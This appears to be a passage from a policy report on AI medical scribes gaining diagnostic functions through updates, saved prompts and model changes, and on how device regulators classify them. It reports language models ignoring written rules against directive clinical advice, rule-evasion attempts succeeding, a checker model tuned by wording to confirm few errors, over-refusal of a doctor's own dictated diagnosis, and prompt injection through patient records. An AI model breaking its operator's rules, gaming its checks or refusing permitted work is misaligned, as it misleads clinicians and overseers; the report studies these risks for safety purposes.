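This was one of three changes that affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Neither staff use of the tool nor the company's tests initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic now requires every change to the system prompt to pass a broad set of tests for each model.

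The Claude Code case was performance drift in a non-medical product, but a clinical product could gain a function in a similar way. Suppose Larkspur's vendor adds clinical coding, which labels each consultation with standard codes for the patient's conditions, to save GPs typing. In the consultation about the cough, the GP named no diagnosis, so the software should use the code for the symptom. If the vendor has told the model to prefer specific codes, the model might instead choose the code for a cough caused by medication. That would put a diagnosis in the patient's record, although the vendor did not intend to build a diagnostic feature. The TGA counts coding as administrative when the codes match what was explicitly said in the consultation.

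A side effect doesn't have the name, the release note or the person responsible for testing that a deliberate feature usually has, so the vendor has to find it in the product's outputs. In *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a presentation for the TGA, Harradine (2026) tells manufacturers to monitor continuously for functions that may make a scribe a medical device.

### How small updates add up

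The MHRA workshop report says that a manufacturer can handle some updates within its existing change-control procedures. More substantial updates may change the intended purpose, for example by giving the product more autonomy or more influence over clinical decisions. But a vendor that judges each update separately may find every one minor. Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software* warns that "feature creep" can quickly become "regulatory creep".

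Suppose Larkspur's vendor releases four updates in a year. Before each release, the vendor runs the product on a set of test consultations and measures the share of notes that contain clinical advice nobody gave. It orders a full review if that share has risen by more than three percentage points since the previous version. The original version adds such advice to one note in 500, or 0.2%. All the figures are invented.

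| Version | Vendor's reason | Effect on the note about the cough | Notes with added advice | Rise since previous version | Rise since original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | Records the cough and the ramipril | 0.2% | – | – |
| 1. Reads the medication list | Correct drug names | Adds the dose and start date | 2.0% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 2. Puts "key points" at the top | Faster reading | Places the cough next to the ramipril | 4.5% | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
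| 3. Retrieves prescribing guidance | Links to approved advice | Suggests an alternative to ramipril | 7.0% | 2.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 4. Turns the plan into draft tasks | Fewer clicks | Prepares a change of prescription for the GP to sign | 7.0% | 0 points | 6.8 points |

No update exceeds the three-point limit, so the vendor never orders a full review. If it had compared each version with the original, the second update would have triggered one. By the end of the year, the practices have a product that finds a possible drug side effect, recommends a different treatment and prepares the prescription. They may have read four accurate release notes, none of which mentioned advice on treatment.

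The updates also affect one another. The guidance might have had little effect in the original product, where the model received only what the GP and patient had said about the ramipril. By the third update, the model also receives the dose, the start date and an instruction to pick out what matters most. A vendor that tested the guidance feature with the other new features switched off could miss the effect of combining them.

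The fourth update does not change the share of notes with added advice at all, because it produces no new advice. What changes is that a suggestion in the note becomes a prescription waiting for a signature. A GP who signs 20 tasks at the end of a busy morning may not notice that one of them was never her idea. Comparing with the original version would not reveal this change either, if the vendor counted only advice. It would also need to track what the software does with each output. (A change control plan can set a fixed baseline and record the total change since then.)

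Larkspur's legal status makes such a build-up harder to catch. According to the MHRA report, products that are not medical devices have no post-market surveillance obligations under the UK device regulations, although they may gain device functions over time. Larkspur starts out as one of these products, so the vendor may have no duty under those regulations to look for evidence that Larkspur has become a medical device.

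### The Australian review of digital scribes

A review by the TGA gives the best evidence of how far real scribes have moved beyond documentation. In *Digital Scribes*, its form for suppliers, the regulator explained that scribes had begun as simple transcription tools but were rapidly gaining features such as clinical inferences, recommendations and diagnostic suggestions. It was concerned that nobody had validated these outputs and that they could mislead clinicians.

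The TGA identified about 100 suppliers in Australia and sent them a voluntary survey, which drew 40 responses. It then examined 12 of the most widely used products, from companies including Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports the results, which the TGA published as its digital scribe review outcomes:

| Finding | Products |
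|---|---|
| Had functions likely to meet the definition of a medical device | 8 |
| Needed more information | 2 |
| Unlikely to be medical devices | 2 |

According to Information Age, the functions at issue analysed information and generated outputs that could influence clinical decisions, including recommendations on diagnosis and treatment. The TGA was also concerned that users could not always tell how a scribe had selected or prioritised the information behind a recommendation. It noted that makers had originally designed and marketed many of these products for transcription, documentation and administrative work, and that some suppliers might not have considered the device rules before. This is consistent with products gaining functions over time, but it does not show whether those functions came through many small updates or one large one.

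Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, had previewed the review's findings at a conference in Sydney in early August. According to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), she said the review had found "scope creep", AI that influenced clinicians' decisions and a lack of monitoring controls. After a year of discussions with companies, the TGA was moving to compliance action against those that had supplied a scribe operating as a medical device without seeking approval. A health department spokesperson said in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety* that the TGA does not comment on individual products, so a practice may not be able to find out how the TGA judged the scribe it uses.

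The TGA chose the most widely used products, so the figure of eight in 12 does not apply to the whole market. If each of the 12 came from a different supplier, anywhere from about 8% to about 98% of Australian suppliers could have a product with such functions. "Likely to meet the definition" is a judgement about legal status and does not mean that the functions worked badly. The counts also do not measure how often clinicians used these functions, how often they followed the advice or whether any patient was harmed.

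The review probably covers more of the features that vendors built than of the side effects, because vendors can describe only the functions they know about. Larkspur's vendor, for example, could honestly have called its original product a summariser even though the product added advice to one note in 500.

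## User instructions that add functions

A GP can give Larkspur a new function by typing one sentence into its instruction box, with no change to the vendor's code or the provider's model. The vendor meant the box for requests such as a shorter note or a different layout, but nothing limits clinicians to those.

NHS England warns that users might get suggested diagnoses, a list of missing parts of the consultation, prompts that call for action, or feedback on a practitioner's performance. An innocent request could produce any of these. After the consultation about the dry cough, the GP might type "list what needs doing", wanting only her own plan for a review in two weeks, and the model might add a chest X-ray and a change of blood-pressure drug. A trainee who types "how did that go?" gets an assessment of their consulting skills from software that nobody has tested for that purpose.

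A typed instruction affects one note, but a template affects every note that uses it. Clinicians can add headings such as "Differential diagnosis" themselves, with the same effect as the vendor's "Impression" heading. A saved prompt lasts longest, because it can run on every consultation for years, and colleagues may copy it without knowing why its author included each line.

### What clinicians ask for

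Duke University Health System in North Carolina has published unusually detailed figures on such prompts. They come from Scout, a tool its innovation institute built to search one patient's record and write answers with citations. Scout is not a scribe, but its users also instruct it in free text. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 80,465 requests that 2,635 users made over 11 months. Saved prompts accounted for 19.0% of requests. In another 26.5%, users repeated wording on at least two patients' records without saving it. Nearly half of requests therefore used prompts that someone had written earlier, often for a different patient.

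Scout's developers say that it "does not diagnose or recommend treatment", but some users asked for something close to that. One asked for the correct triage level for an emergency patient, based on the vital signs, history and medicines. Another asked for an overnight assessment and plan in intensive care. Yeh and colleagues put 14.7% of requests in a category called "evaluate or derive". This category includes risk assessments and recommendations, but also simple calculations and checks against the entry criteria of clinical trials, so only part of it would fall outside Scout's purpose. They sorted the prompts with a language model that did not see Scout's replies, so the figures cover only what users asked for.

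*TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, an article from the Australian college of GPs (RACGP), quotes a TGA report in which users said that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond those the clinician had stated. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the users had asked for these suggestions.

### From a change of style to a differential diagnosis

Suppose the GP gives Larkspur three different instructions for the consultation about the cough.

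She types "use bullet points and proper medical terms". Larkspur writes "Dry cough, 3 weeks. Ramipril started 2 months ago. Chest clear on auscultation. Review in 2 weeks if not resolved." This is still a summary, because every line restates something that she or the patient said. But rewording can add clinical meaning. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026) describes a clinician who asked whether the patient could hear any voices. The scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with the translation, but the study warns that such wording may imply a more specific assessment than took place. If Larkspur turned "your chest sounds clear" into "no evidence of pneumonia", it would be drawing a conclusion from the finding instead of translating it.

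The GP types "tell me if anything is missing". If the practice's template has a field for smoking, Larkspur might answer "Smoking status: not recorded", after comparing the note with a predefined form. But it might also write "You did not ask about weight loss or coughing up blood". This changes the product's function, because the model has to compare the consultation with what it learned in training about coughs. The TGA counts checks for empty fields and incomplete forms as administrative, and the MHRA allows "reminders or checks for potentially missing data" in a product that is not a medical device. Neither regulator's example covers a judgement about which questions a doctor should have asked. The GP cannot know from the wording of her instruction which kind of answer she will get.

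She types "add a differential diagnosis", meaning a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Larkspur lists a side effect of ramipril, a post-viral cough, asthma and acid reflux. The GP mentioned none of these, so the scribe is now suggesting diagnoses. If she had told the patient "this could be viral, or it could be the ramipril", the same instruction might only have set out her own thinking. The TGA's table of functions makes the same distinction, referring to conclusions "not identified by the health practitioner". A practice therefore can't tell which of its saved prompts are safe just by reading them. It also needs to check what they produce in consultations where the doctor said little.

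Many real prompts ask for both summary and judgement. A Duke user told Scout that it was a "shrewd internal medicine physician" preparing a patient for surgery, and asked for a summary "with attention to perioperative risks". The user may have seen this as a way to get a better summary, but the prompt leaves the model to decide which parts of the history are risks. About 10% of requests to Scout gave the model a role.

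### The Weissman experiment

The vendor's standing instructions are supposed to stop the model from fulfilling out-of-scope user requests. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested how effectively written rules restrict the May and October 2024 versions of two general models, GPT-4 and Llama-3. The study based its rules on guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Under that guidance, software that gives a clinician a specific directive on diagnosis or treatment counts as a device, particularly in an emergency, when the clinician has no time to review its reasoning.

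Each conversation began with a prompt that described the model as a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorisation as a device. The prompt allowed the model to offer information to support a professional's decision, but not to replace or direct the professional's judgement. It listed a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction in a severe acute illness as an example of a breach. The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care for an invented patient, followed by advice on an emergency. They ran each of five clinical settings five times, producing 25 emergency responses per model.

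| Setting | Emergency |
|---|---|
| Cardiology | Cardiac arrest |
| Family medicine | Sepsis |
| Immunology | Anaphylaxis |
| Neurology | Acute stroke |
| Psychiatry | Opioid overdose |

In the emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's contained device-like advice. Weissman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much longer prompt that included 48 examples of device and non-device advice copied from the FDA's guidance. The overall rates stayed the same, although the rates in individual settings changed. Attempts to get round the rules often succeeded, but in most cases the models broke them without any such attempt.

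The same prompts worked for preventive care, where neither model gave a device-like final answer. A vendor that tested its rules only on routine questions would have concluded that the models followed them. All the emergency advice was clinically appropriate, and some of it, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was what a bystander should do. Withholding that advice would have complied with the rules but made the model less useful to the patient.

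The result does not carry over directly to scribes. Weissman and colleagues openly asked the models for advice, whereas most scribe users ask for a note. Their rule was also subtle, because it allowed support for a decision but not direction, while Larkspur's instruction to add nothing is simpler to follow. Both models are now obsolete, and the researchers did not try other ways of prompting them. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models or on commercial scribes. *One note in three* tested commercial scribes in 2026 for errors in their notes, but did not ask them for anything beyond a note. The experiment is good evidence that a vendor should test a written rule on hard cases before relying on it, but it gives no estimate of how often a current scribe would break one.

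### When a saved prompt meets a new model

The effect of a saved prompt can also change without anyone editing the prompt. Suppose a GP at one of the Larkspur practices saved the instruction "end with anything worth noting" two years ago. With the old model, the instruction usually produced a reminder of the follow-up date, and she stopped thinking about the instruction.

In the invented figures for Larkspur's change of model, the gap *d* between the scores for stopping and continuing was 6.2 on the old model and 2.9 on the new one, and the chance of added advice is 1/(1 + *e*ᵈ). Suppose the saved prompt lowers *d* by 3 on each model, to 3.2 on the old one and −0.1 on the new one.

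| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the saved prompt | 0.2% | 5% |
| With the saved prompt | 4% | 52% |

With the prompt and the new model together, advice appears in 52% of notes, although the prompt alone adds about four percentage points and the new model alone about five. The combined figure is well above the roughly 9% that simple addition would give because the effects add up in the scores and not in the probabilities. Neither the GP nor the vendor has tested this combination, which now runs every day. A GP who tried the prompt on 20 consultations before saving it had a 45% chance of seeing no advice, and if the vendor tested the new model without any saved prompts, it found advice in 5% of notes.

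Experiments outside medicine confirm that the effect of an update depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive versions of several models with the same two prompts for judging whether a document answers a search query. Updated models got some judgments wrong that earlier versions had got right (negative flips), and this happened far more often with one prompt than the other in nearly every model family. By the same logic, a vendor that tests a new model only with its own standard prompt learns little about how the model will respond to a particular GP's saved prompt.

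The vendor may not have its customers' saved prompts, or may not have permission to run them. The GP has the prompt but probably does not know that the model has changed. None of the three scribes in *One note in three* provided a version identifier, so the auditors could only label their results by date.

Retesting is also a lot of work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio reruns its tests on a new model, rewrites the prompts that fail and repeats this until everything passes. Its first migration took a couple of months, and a more structured process cut this to a couple of weeks. Tursio was dealing with its own prompts, whereas at Duke, users had saved 752 prompts. Testing each on just five patients, the minimum Duke requires before a user shares a prompt with a few colleagues, would mean checking 3,760 outputs after every change of model.

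Text in a patient's record can also act as an instruction, because the model receives it along with the rest of its input. NHS England warns that attackers can use such hidden instructions to extract personal data.

### Safeguards and how they fail

Suppliers on NHS England's registry of scribes must build in safeguards, but they certify their own compliance, and NHS England says it carries out only preliminary completion checks. A practice therefore has to ask what the safeguards are and how the supplier tested them. An on-screen warning is not enough, because the MHRA and the TGA both expect manufacturers to reduce foreseeable misuse through design or other protective measures before they turn to warnings.

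**Restricted tasks.** The vendor can replace the free-text box with a list of choices, such as "shorter", "letter to patient" or "referral letter". Delegates at the MHRA workshop suggested restricting responses to predefined uses and disabling diagnostic outputs in tools that are not meant for clinical decisions. A restriction can also cover a single task, such as calculating doses. When clinicians tested a discharge-summary prompt for Scout, the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The errors looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot them. Duke's team told the model to copy medication details word for word and banned dose calculations, first in that prompt and eventually in Scout's system prompt, so that the ban applied to every user.

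A list of permitted tasks does not prevent a forbidden task from being done as part of a permitted one. For example, a referral letter needs a reason for referral, and if the GP has not given one, the model may supply a diagnosis. A restriction that exists only as text in the system prompt, such as the ban on dose calculations, also depends on the model following it, which is what failed in the Weissman experiment.

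A practice can lock its templates so that clinicians use only those somebody has checked. Duke does this in stages, requiring more evidence as more people use a prompt. A clinician can save a prompt for personal use with no review beyond checking each output. Before the clinician shares it with up to about five people, a local team must test it on at least five patients, and it must succeed more than 85% of the time on accuracy, completeness and relevance. For about six to 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs and add safety to the criteria.

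These thresholds are better suited to catching bad answers than new functions. A suggested diagnosis can pass because it is accurate, complete and relevant, even if it is a new function. If a prompt adds advice to 5% of notes, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of five test cases will contain it, and a 21% chance that none of 30 will. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. A locked template also stays the same when the underlying model changes, and any bad heading in it reaches everyone who uses it.

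Locking also has drawbacks for users. Clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) asked for templates suited to their specialty and type of visit because a generic draft did not fit. At Duke, restrictions on who could write prompts led people to do the work in personal documents, where the institution could no longer see it.

**Output checks.** A second program, often another language model, can compare the draft with the transcript and remove or flag anything the clinician did not say. The checker needs the transcript because "consider an alternative to ramipril" belongs in the note if the GP said it. This approach is promising for catching unwanted additions. *One note in three* cites a benchmark in which the best AI checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries.

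The result depends heavily on how the vendor words the checker's instructions, though. The auditors gave the same model the same 1,295 suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction to reject any finding it could reasonably dispute, and 79.0% under a lenient one. A vendor can therefore make its scribe look well controlled by writing instructions that lead the checker to confirm few errors.

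False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a checker catches 90% of notes with added advice and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 5% of notes contain added advice, the checker correctly flags 45 of every 1,000 notes and wrongly flags about 48. If only one note in 500 contains it, the checker correctly flags about two and wrongly flags about 50. Clinicians who see that many false alarms will probably start to dismiss the checker's warnings. A check can also come too late. In the Weissman experiment, Llama-3 displayed device-like advice in four of its answers on preventive care, then quickly replaced it with an apology saying it could not help. The researchers counted the final text as acceptable, but a user could already have read the advice.

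**Refusals.** The model can decline the request or point the user elsewhere. Zhou recommends this for out-of-scope questions in regulated software, even when the answer would be technically correct, and wants vendors to test for it explicitly. A model can refuse too little, as GPT-4 did in the emergencies, or too much. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026), which tests an AI agent for recording brain activity, therefore counts it as a failure when the model rejects a feasible request as unsupported. With Larkspur, a GP might dictate her own differential diagnosis and the scribe might refuse to write it down because its rules forbid differential diagnoses, which would leave the most important part of her reasoning out of the note.

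### Do strict limits drive users to chatbots?

Some delegates at the MHRA workshop were concerned that strong guardrails may make a product less attractive, and that users could get the same advice from a general-purpose chatbot, which may lack those guardrails and have less oversight. The discussion was mainly about patients, but the argument applies to clinicians too. A GP whose scribe is blocked from suggesting diagnoses can paste the transcript into a chatbot on her phone. The practice would then have no record of the request, and the patient's data would have left the approved system.

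Physicians certainly have access to chatbots. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (2026), an article on patient privacy, cites a figure that 72% of physicians use AI in their practice in 2026, and says that much of this use is on consumer tools. This does not show that limits on other products led physicians to use consumer tools. Duke's experience is more relevant because restrictions there did move prompt-writing out of sight, though into private documents and not necessarily into other chatbots.

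Delegates at the workshop replied that limits improve safety by preventing use beyond what the manufacturer has validated. They also recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients would rely on regulated sources. The argument for limits is sound for the product itself, but it doesn't address what users do when they reach those limits. Scribe vendors and GP practices can't control whether unregulated models give medical advice.

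A better reason to keep the limits in a scribe is that later readers of a note cannot tell the scribe's diagnosis from the doctor's. A GP who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis knows that she asked and that a machine answered, but a diagnosis added by her scribe appears among her own findings and under her name. If doctors want a second opinion from software, a separate tool tested for that purpose would serve them better than a summariser with loose rules. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that authorising models for general decision support would probably be easier than confining them to a single use, but that he didn't think anyone yet knew how to ensure safety across such a broad scope.

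Limits on custom prompts also do less harm when the product already does what users legitimately want. In the study of clinicians' edits, several requests were for a more faithful scribe that would "record what the clinician says" and hedge its wording by default. A vendor can provide both without adding a clinical function, and users would then have fewer reasons to write custom prompts.

Yeh and colleagues favour letting clinicians write their own prompts, with every use logged and more review as more people use a prompt. They work for the institute that built Scout, and a practice that buys a commercial scribe may not have access to such logs. Even at Duke, only two of the 752 saved prompts had completed central review by August 2026. The rest remained with individuals or small groups, and the only check on personal prompts was the clinician reading the answer.

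## When a new function makes the product a medical device

Larkspur's vendor sold it as a summariser, but it now suggests diagnoses to some users. The vendor's legal duties depend on whether this makes Larkspur a medical device. A device's manufacturer must show that the device is safe and does its job, keep collecting evidence once people are using it, and report serious incidents to the regulator. Device law does not impose these duties on vendors of other products. "Qualification" is the legal term for deciding whether a product is a device. "Classification" then assigns the device to a risk class, which determines how much outside checking it needs before sale.

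### The test in Great Britain

A product is a medical device in Great Britain if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. In July 2026 the MHRA explained that a scribe does not become a device just because a doctor uses it or because it contains a language model. The MHRA compares a scribe to software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The summary may help them choose a treatment, but documenting a meeting is not in itself a medical purpose.

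Four of the MHRA's nine examples show where the boundary lies.

| Product | What the manufacturer offers | Device? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | A summary for the clinician to review, with nothing beyond what was discussed | No |
| Summary with "generated insights" | The same, plus an option that suggests diagnoses, follow-up or treatment | Yes |
| Plain summary with medical claims | The same function as the plain summary, but the maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
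| Agent that orders tests | Saves its notes without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them | Yes |

The plain summary and the one with medical claims could run on identical code. A vendor's marketing department can therefore turn a scribe into a medical device by adding a medical claim to the website, and no test of the software would reveal the change. In the insights example, the maker says the product only summarises, but the interface and sales material present it as doing more.

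Larkspur would probably have stayed outside the device rules after its first update, which read the medication list, because the MHRA allows a scribe to add existing information from the record to a draft. The third update, which suggested an alternative to ramipril, closely resembles the insights example. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reconsider whether the device rules apply every time they change the product, so Larkspur's vendor should have noticed this before release.

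Great Britain sorts medical devices into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that a Class I device meets the rules, but any higher class needs a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. A scribe's class depends mainly on whether it allows "direct diagnosis". It does if it gives a diagnosis by itself or supplies decisive information for one, or if its maker claims that it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. A scribe that allows direct diagnosis is in Class IIa, while most other software devices are in Class I.

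Larkspur would be a Class IIa device if it gave a probability that ramipril had caused the cough and the vendor meant GPs to rely on that figure when choosing treatment. An unranked list of four possible causes is harder to classify, though advertising it as help with diagnosis would be enough by itself to make the product a medical device. Much depends on the vendor's judgement. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), members of the programme's expert committee pointed out that nobody verifies the intended purpose statement of a Class I device when it enters the market.

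### The NHS's earlier position on summaries

The NHS used to draw the line at summarisation. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported that in April 2025 NHS England considered products that only transcribe "likely not medical devices", but thought that those using generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify". Two months later, SSLMCs, an organisation of local medical committees, told GPs that NHS England now required any scribe that summarises consultations to have at least Class I status.

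NHS England and the MHRA announced the current position in NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders that the head of the MHRA also signed. They said that some scribes "solely intended to transcribe and summarise" are not medical devices, and neither are some that draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. They described the approach as proportionate to risk.

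Under the 2025 position, Larkspur would have been a Class I device from the start, and its vendor would already have had a legal duty to monitor it when the advice about ramipril first appeared. Under the 2026 position, the vendor has no such duty as long as Larkspur only summarises.

The stricter rule may not have achieved much in practice, though. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of products on the market in November 2025, found 118 scribes. Only nine explicitly claimed Class I status, and the reviewers could confirm that six of those were on the MHRA's register. These figures show that a practice would have struggled to check a scribe's status from public information. They don't measure how many vendors broke the rule, because not all 118 scribes were on sale in the UK and some may only have transcribed.

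### Australia

The TGA uses many of the same examples as the MHRA but adds a table that treats each function separately. A vendor has to describe the intended purpose of every function, and one scribe can contain both device and non-device functions. For example, a chatbot inside a scribe is administrative while it helps users find information, but becomes a device function once it produces its own clinical conclusions. Summarising a patient's record is administrative if the software does not assess the clinical significance of what it includes.

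The table still does not settle whether Larkspur would be a device if it chose which parts of a patient's history to put in a referral letter but suggested no diagnosis or treatment. It would fail the TGA's condition that a non-device letter writer must not determine what is relevant, but the table counts selection as a device function only when the software uses it to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions. The MHRA's matching example has no condition about relevance, so the same letter writer could be less likely to count as a device in Britain than in Australia.

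Australian developers must regularly assess whether changes to a product affect its intended purpose. If an update adds a therapeutic function, the developer must remove the function, establish that the product qualifies for an exemption for decision support software, or stop supplying the product until it is on the national register. The TGA also tells clinicians to check whether updates have changed what a product is for.

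To qualify for the exemption, a scribe may only make recommendations to a health professional, must not replace clinical judgement and must show how it produced each recommendation. It also must not analyse information from another medical device. Larkspur might qualify if it showed its reasoning about ramipril, but probably not if it also analysed readings from the patient's blood pressure monitor. An exempt product is still a regulated device, so its maker has to notify the TGA and be able to show that it meets the safety and performance requirements.

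### The United States

American law is more permissive towards advice given to doctors. Since 2016 it has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version published three weeks earlier, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. A software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

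1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
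4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A suggested diagnosis can therefore make a scribe a device in Britain but not in the United States. If Larkspur listed possible causes of the cough, with supporting reasons and a guideline citation, it might meet all four criteria. The invented line "Impression: post-viral cough, no further action" would fail the fourth criterion because it gives no reasons and reads as the GP's own opinion.

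The FDA used to be stricter about software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now chooses not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software can still legally be a device. The law firm Katten expects the FDA to keep regulating software that issues time-critical directives (*FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*). If so, much of the emergency advice in the Weissman experiment would probably still count as device-like.

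### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose, but lawyers disagree about whether software that writes summaries is a device. Blatti (2025), in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices*, argues that documentation tools can be devices even if they never suggest a diagnosis, because doctors base their diagnoses on the information these tools select and present. Following the software guidance that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group updated in 2025, he considers what the software does to the data, whether it benefits an individual patient and whether its purpose is medical. He acknowledges that earlier scholars tended to disagree, and he cites American writers who do not regard such tools as devices in the United States.

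If Blatti is right, Larkspur was a device in the EU from the day it went on sale. It would also be a device in Northern Ireland, where the EU regulation applies, but might not be one in Great Britain. The EU also puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher.

| | Only summarises | Suggests diagnoses to a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Not a device | Device, in Class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis |
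| Australia | Not a device | Device, possibly exempt from registration |
| United States | Generally not regarded as a device | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| EU | Disputed | Device, in Class IIa or higher |

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems. Blatti explains that an AI system used in healthcare is high-risk only if it is a medical device that the law requires an outside body to assess, or if it has one of the uses that the Act lists separately. Because vendors assess the risk class of their own systems, Blatti expects them to avoid the label where they can.

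Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone, including a deploying organisation, who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so vendors should confirm the date in force before planning around it.

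### Stated purpose or actual function?

All these tests are easiest to apply when a vendor builds and describes a function, and work less well when the model produces it by itself or a user asks for it. The MHRA states that "user misuse and unintended outputs do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". Without such a rule, a single user could turn a product into a medical device by typing a prompt that its maker never saw. Doctors have long used drugs and devices for purposes their makers did not intend, and this does not by itself change what the makers have to prove.

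But the MHRA also expects manufacturers to design against foreseeable misuse and consider what a reasonable user would expect the product to do. These expectations are hard to enforce against the vendor of a scribe that is not a device, because the MHRA says its guidance does not generally create enforceable duties and does not cover its approach to non-device products. NHS buyers still have some protection because, according to NHS England, all digital products used in the NHS are subject to safety requirements, including a clinical safety standard that suppliers must follow.

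Delegates at the MHRA workshop in February 2026 felt that when a product gives users definitive statements about their health, its actual functionality and risks should ultimately decide its status. According to the MHRA programme report, they treated disclaimers and particular wording as meaningful signs of a product's status when discussing products in the abstract. When they assessed specific products, with the functions and clinical context spelled out, they relied far more on how the product worked and how people used it.

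The programme report also shows how far a product's actual function can diverge from its stated purpose. The makers of TORTUS checked notes from real consultations for out-of-scope performance and found possible signs of it in about 39% of notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. These figures come from one product and may include false alarms. They are also hard to reconcile with the report's finding that a guardrail against manipulated prompts had no significant effect in real use. A second safeguard, which removes invented content, kept working. Even so, it would be hard to describe what a product with these results does from its documents alone.

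Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer first states a product's intended use, then estimates the risks of that use, reduces them and monitors the product. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) calls this "forward-walking" and argues that it breaks down for language models because users' prompts keep changing the use.

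One example is a tool that helps GPs decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with suspected lung cancer. One GP asks it to examine an X-ray for signs of cancer, as its maker intended. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. By answering, it becomes a tool for lung disease in general, although its maker assessed the risks only for cancer. Training it to make fewer mistakes about other lung diseases may not solve the problem, because this can also make it better at tasks outside its purpose.

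Onitiu and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to explore what the model can do, identify the users, uses and hazards that could follow, and only then define an intended use that they can support with evidence. They propose this as an addition to the current process, not a replacement for it. The main objection is that a general model can do so many things that a manufacturer could never test them all, and a list of every foreseeable use might be too long to guide anyone.

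### Larkspur after a request for a diagnosis

Take the GP who typed "add a differential diagnosis" after the consultation about the cough and got a list of four possible causes.

Under the MHRA's approach, one such request probably leaves Larkspur outside the device rules, because the vendor has described and sold it only as a summariser and it was a user who asked it to do more. The answer could change if the vendor's help page suggested the same prompt, because the vendor would then be presenting the function to users. The hardest case is a vendor that sees in its logs that thousands of GPs ask for diagnoses, says nothing and leaves the function working. The MHRA does not say when knowingly allowing a use counts as intending it.

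The TGA might be stricter. It considers how a reasonable user would use the product given its design and functionality, as well as its marketing, and says that a scribe that makes clinical recommendations is a device. But it also says that intended purpose depends on how the manufacturer describes and presents the product, so a function that appears only when a user prompts for it remains a borderline case.

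If a product's actual functions determined whether it was a device, Larkspur would seem to become one as soon as it produced the list. But Larkspur was already adding advice to one note in 500 before anyone asked for it. If there were no minimum rate, almost every scribe built on a language model would be a device from the start. A minimum rate could prevent that, but a vendor would have to measure its product's rate reliably before it knew its legal position. The delegates' distinction between "you may have this disease" and "you have this disease" also makes Larkspur harder to classify, because a list of possible causes is closer to the first.

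Working backward would have helped earlier, because the vendor itself would have typed the GP's request before launch. It could then have blocked the function, or tested it and sold Larkspur as a medical device. However, Onitiu and colleagues write about models that are already medical devices, and their method does not establish whether a scribe is one.

The most defensible approach is probably to keep the manufacturer's intention as the test but to infer it from more than documents. If a vendor has measured a function, could remove it and chooses to leave it in place, that is good evidence that the vendor intends it, whereas a rare output that surprises the vendor is weak evidence. This approach would avoid classifying every language model as a medical device, but it could also reward vendors for not looking for new functions. It would therefore work only if vendors of products that are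 not medical devices also had to monitor them.

Delegates at the workshop suggested that a vendor whose product is close to the boundary could voluntarily publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and how the vendor prevents unintended new functions. The MHRA could not enforce the statement, but a practice could compare the notes it receives with the vendor's specific promises.

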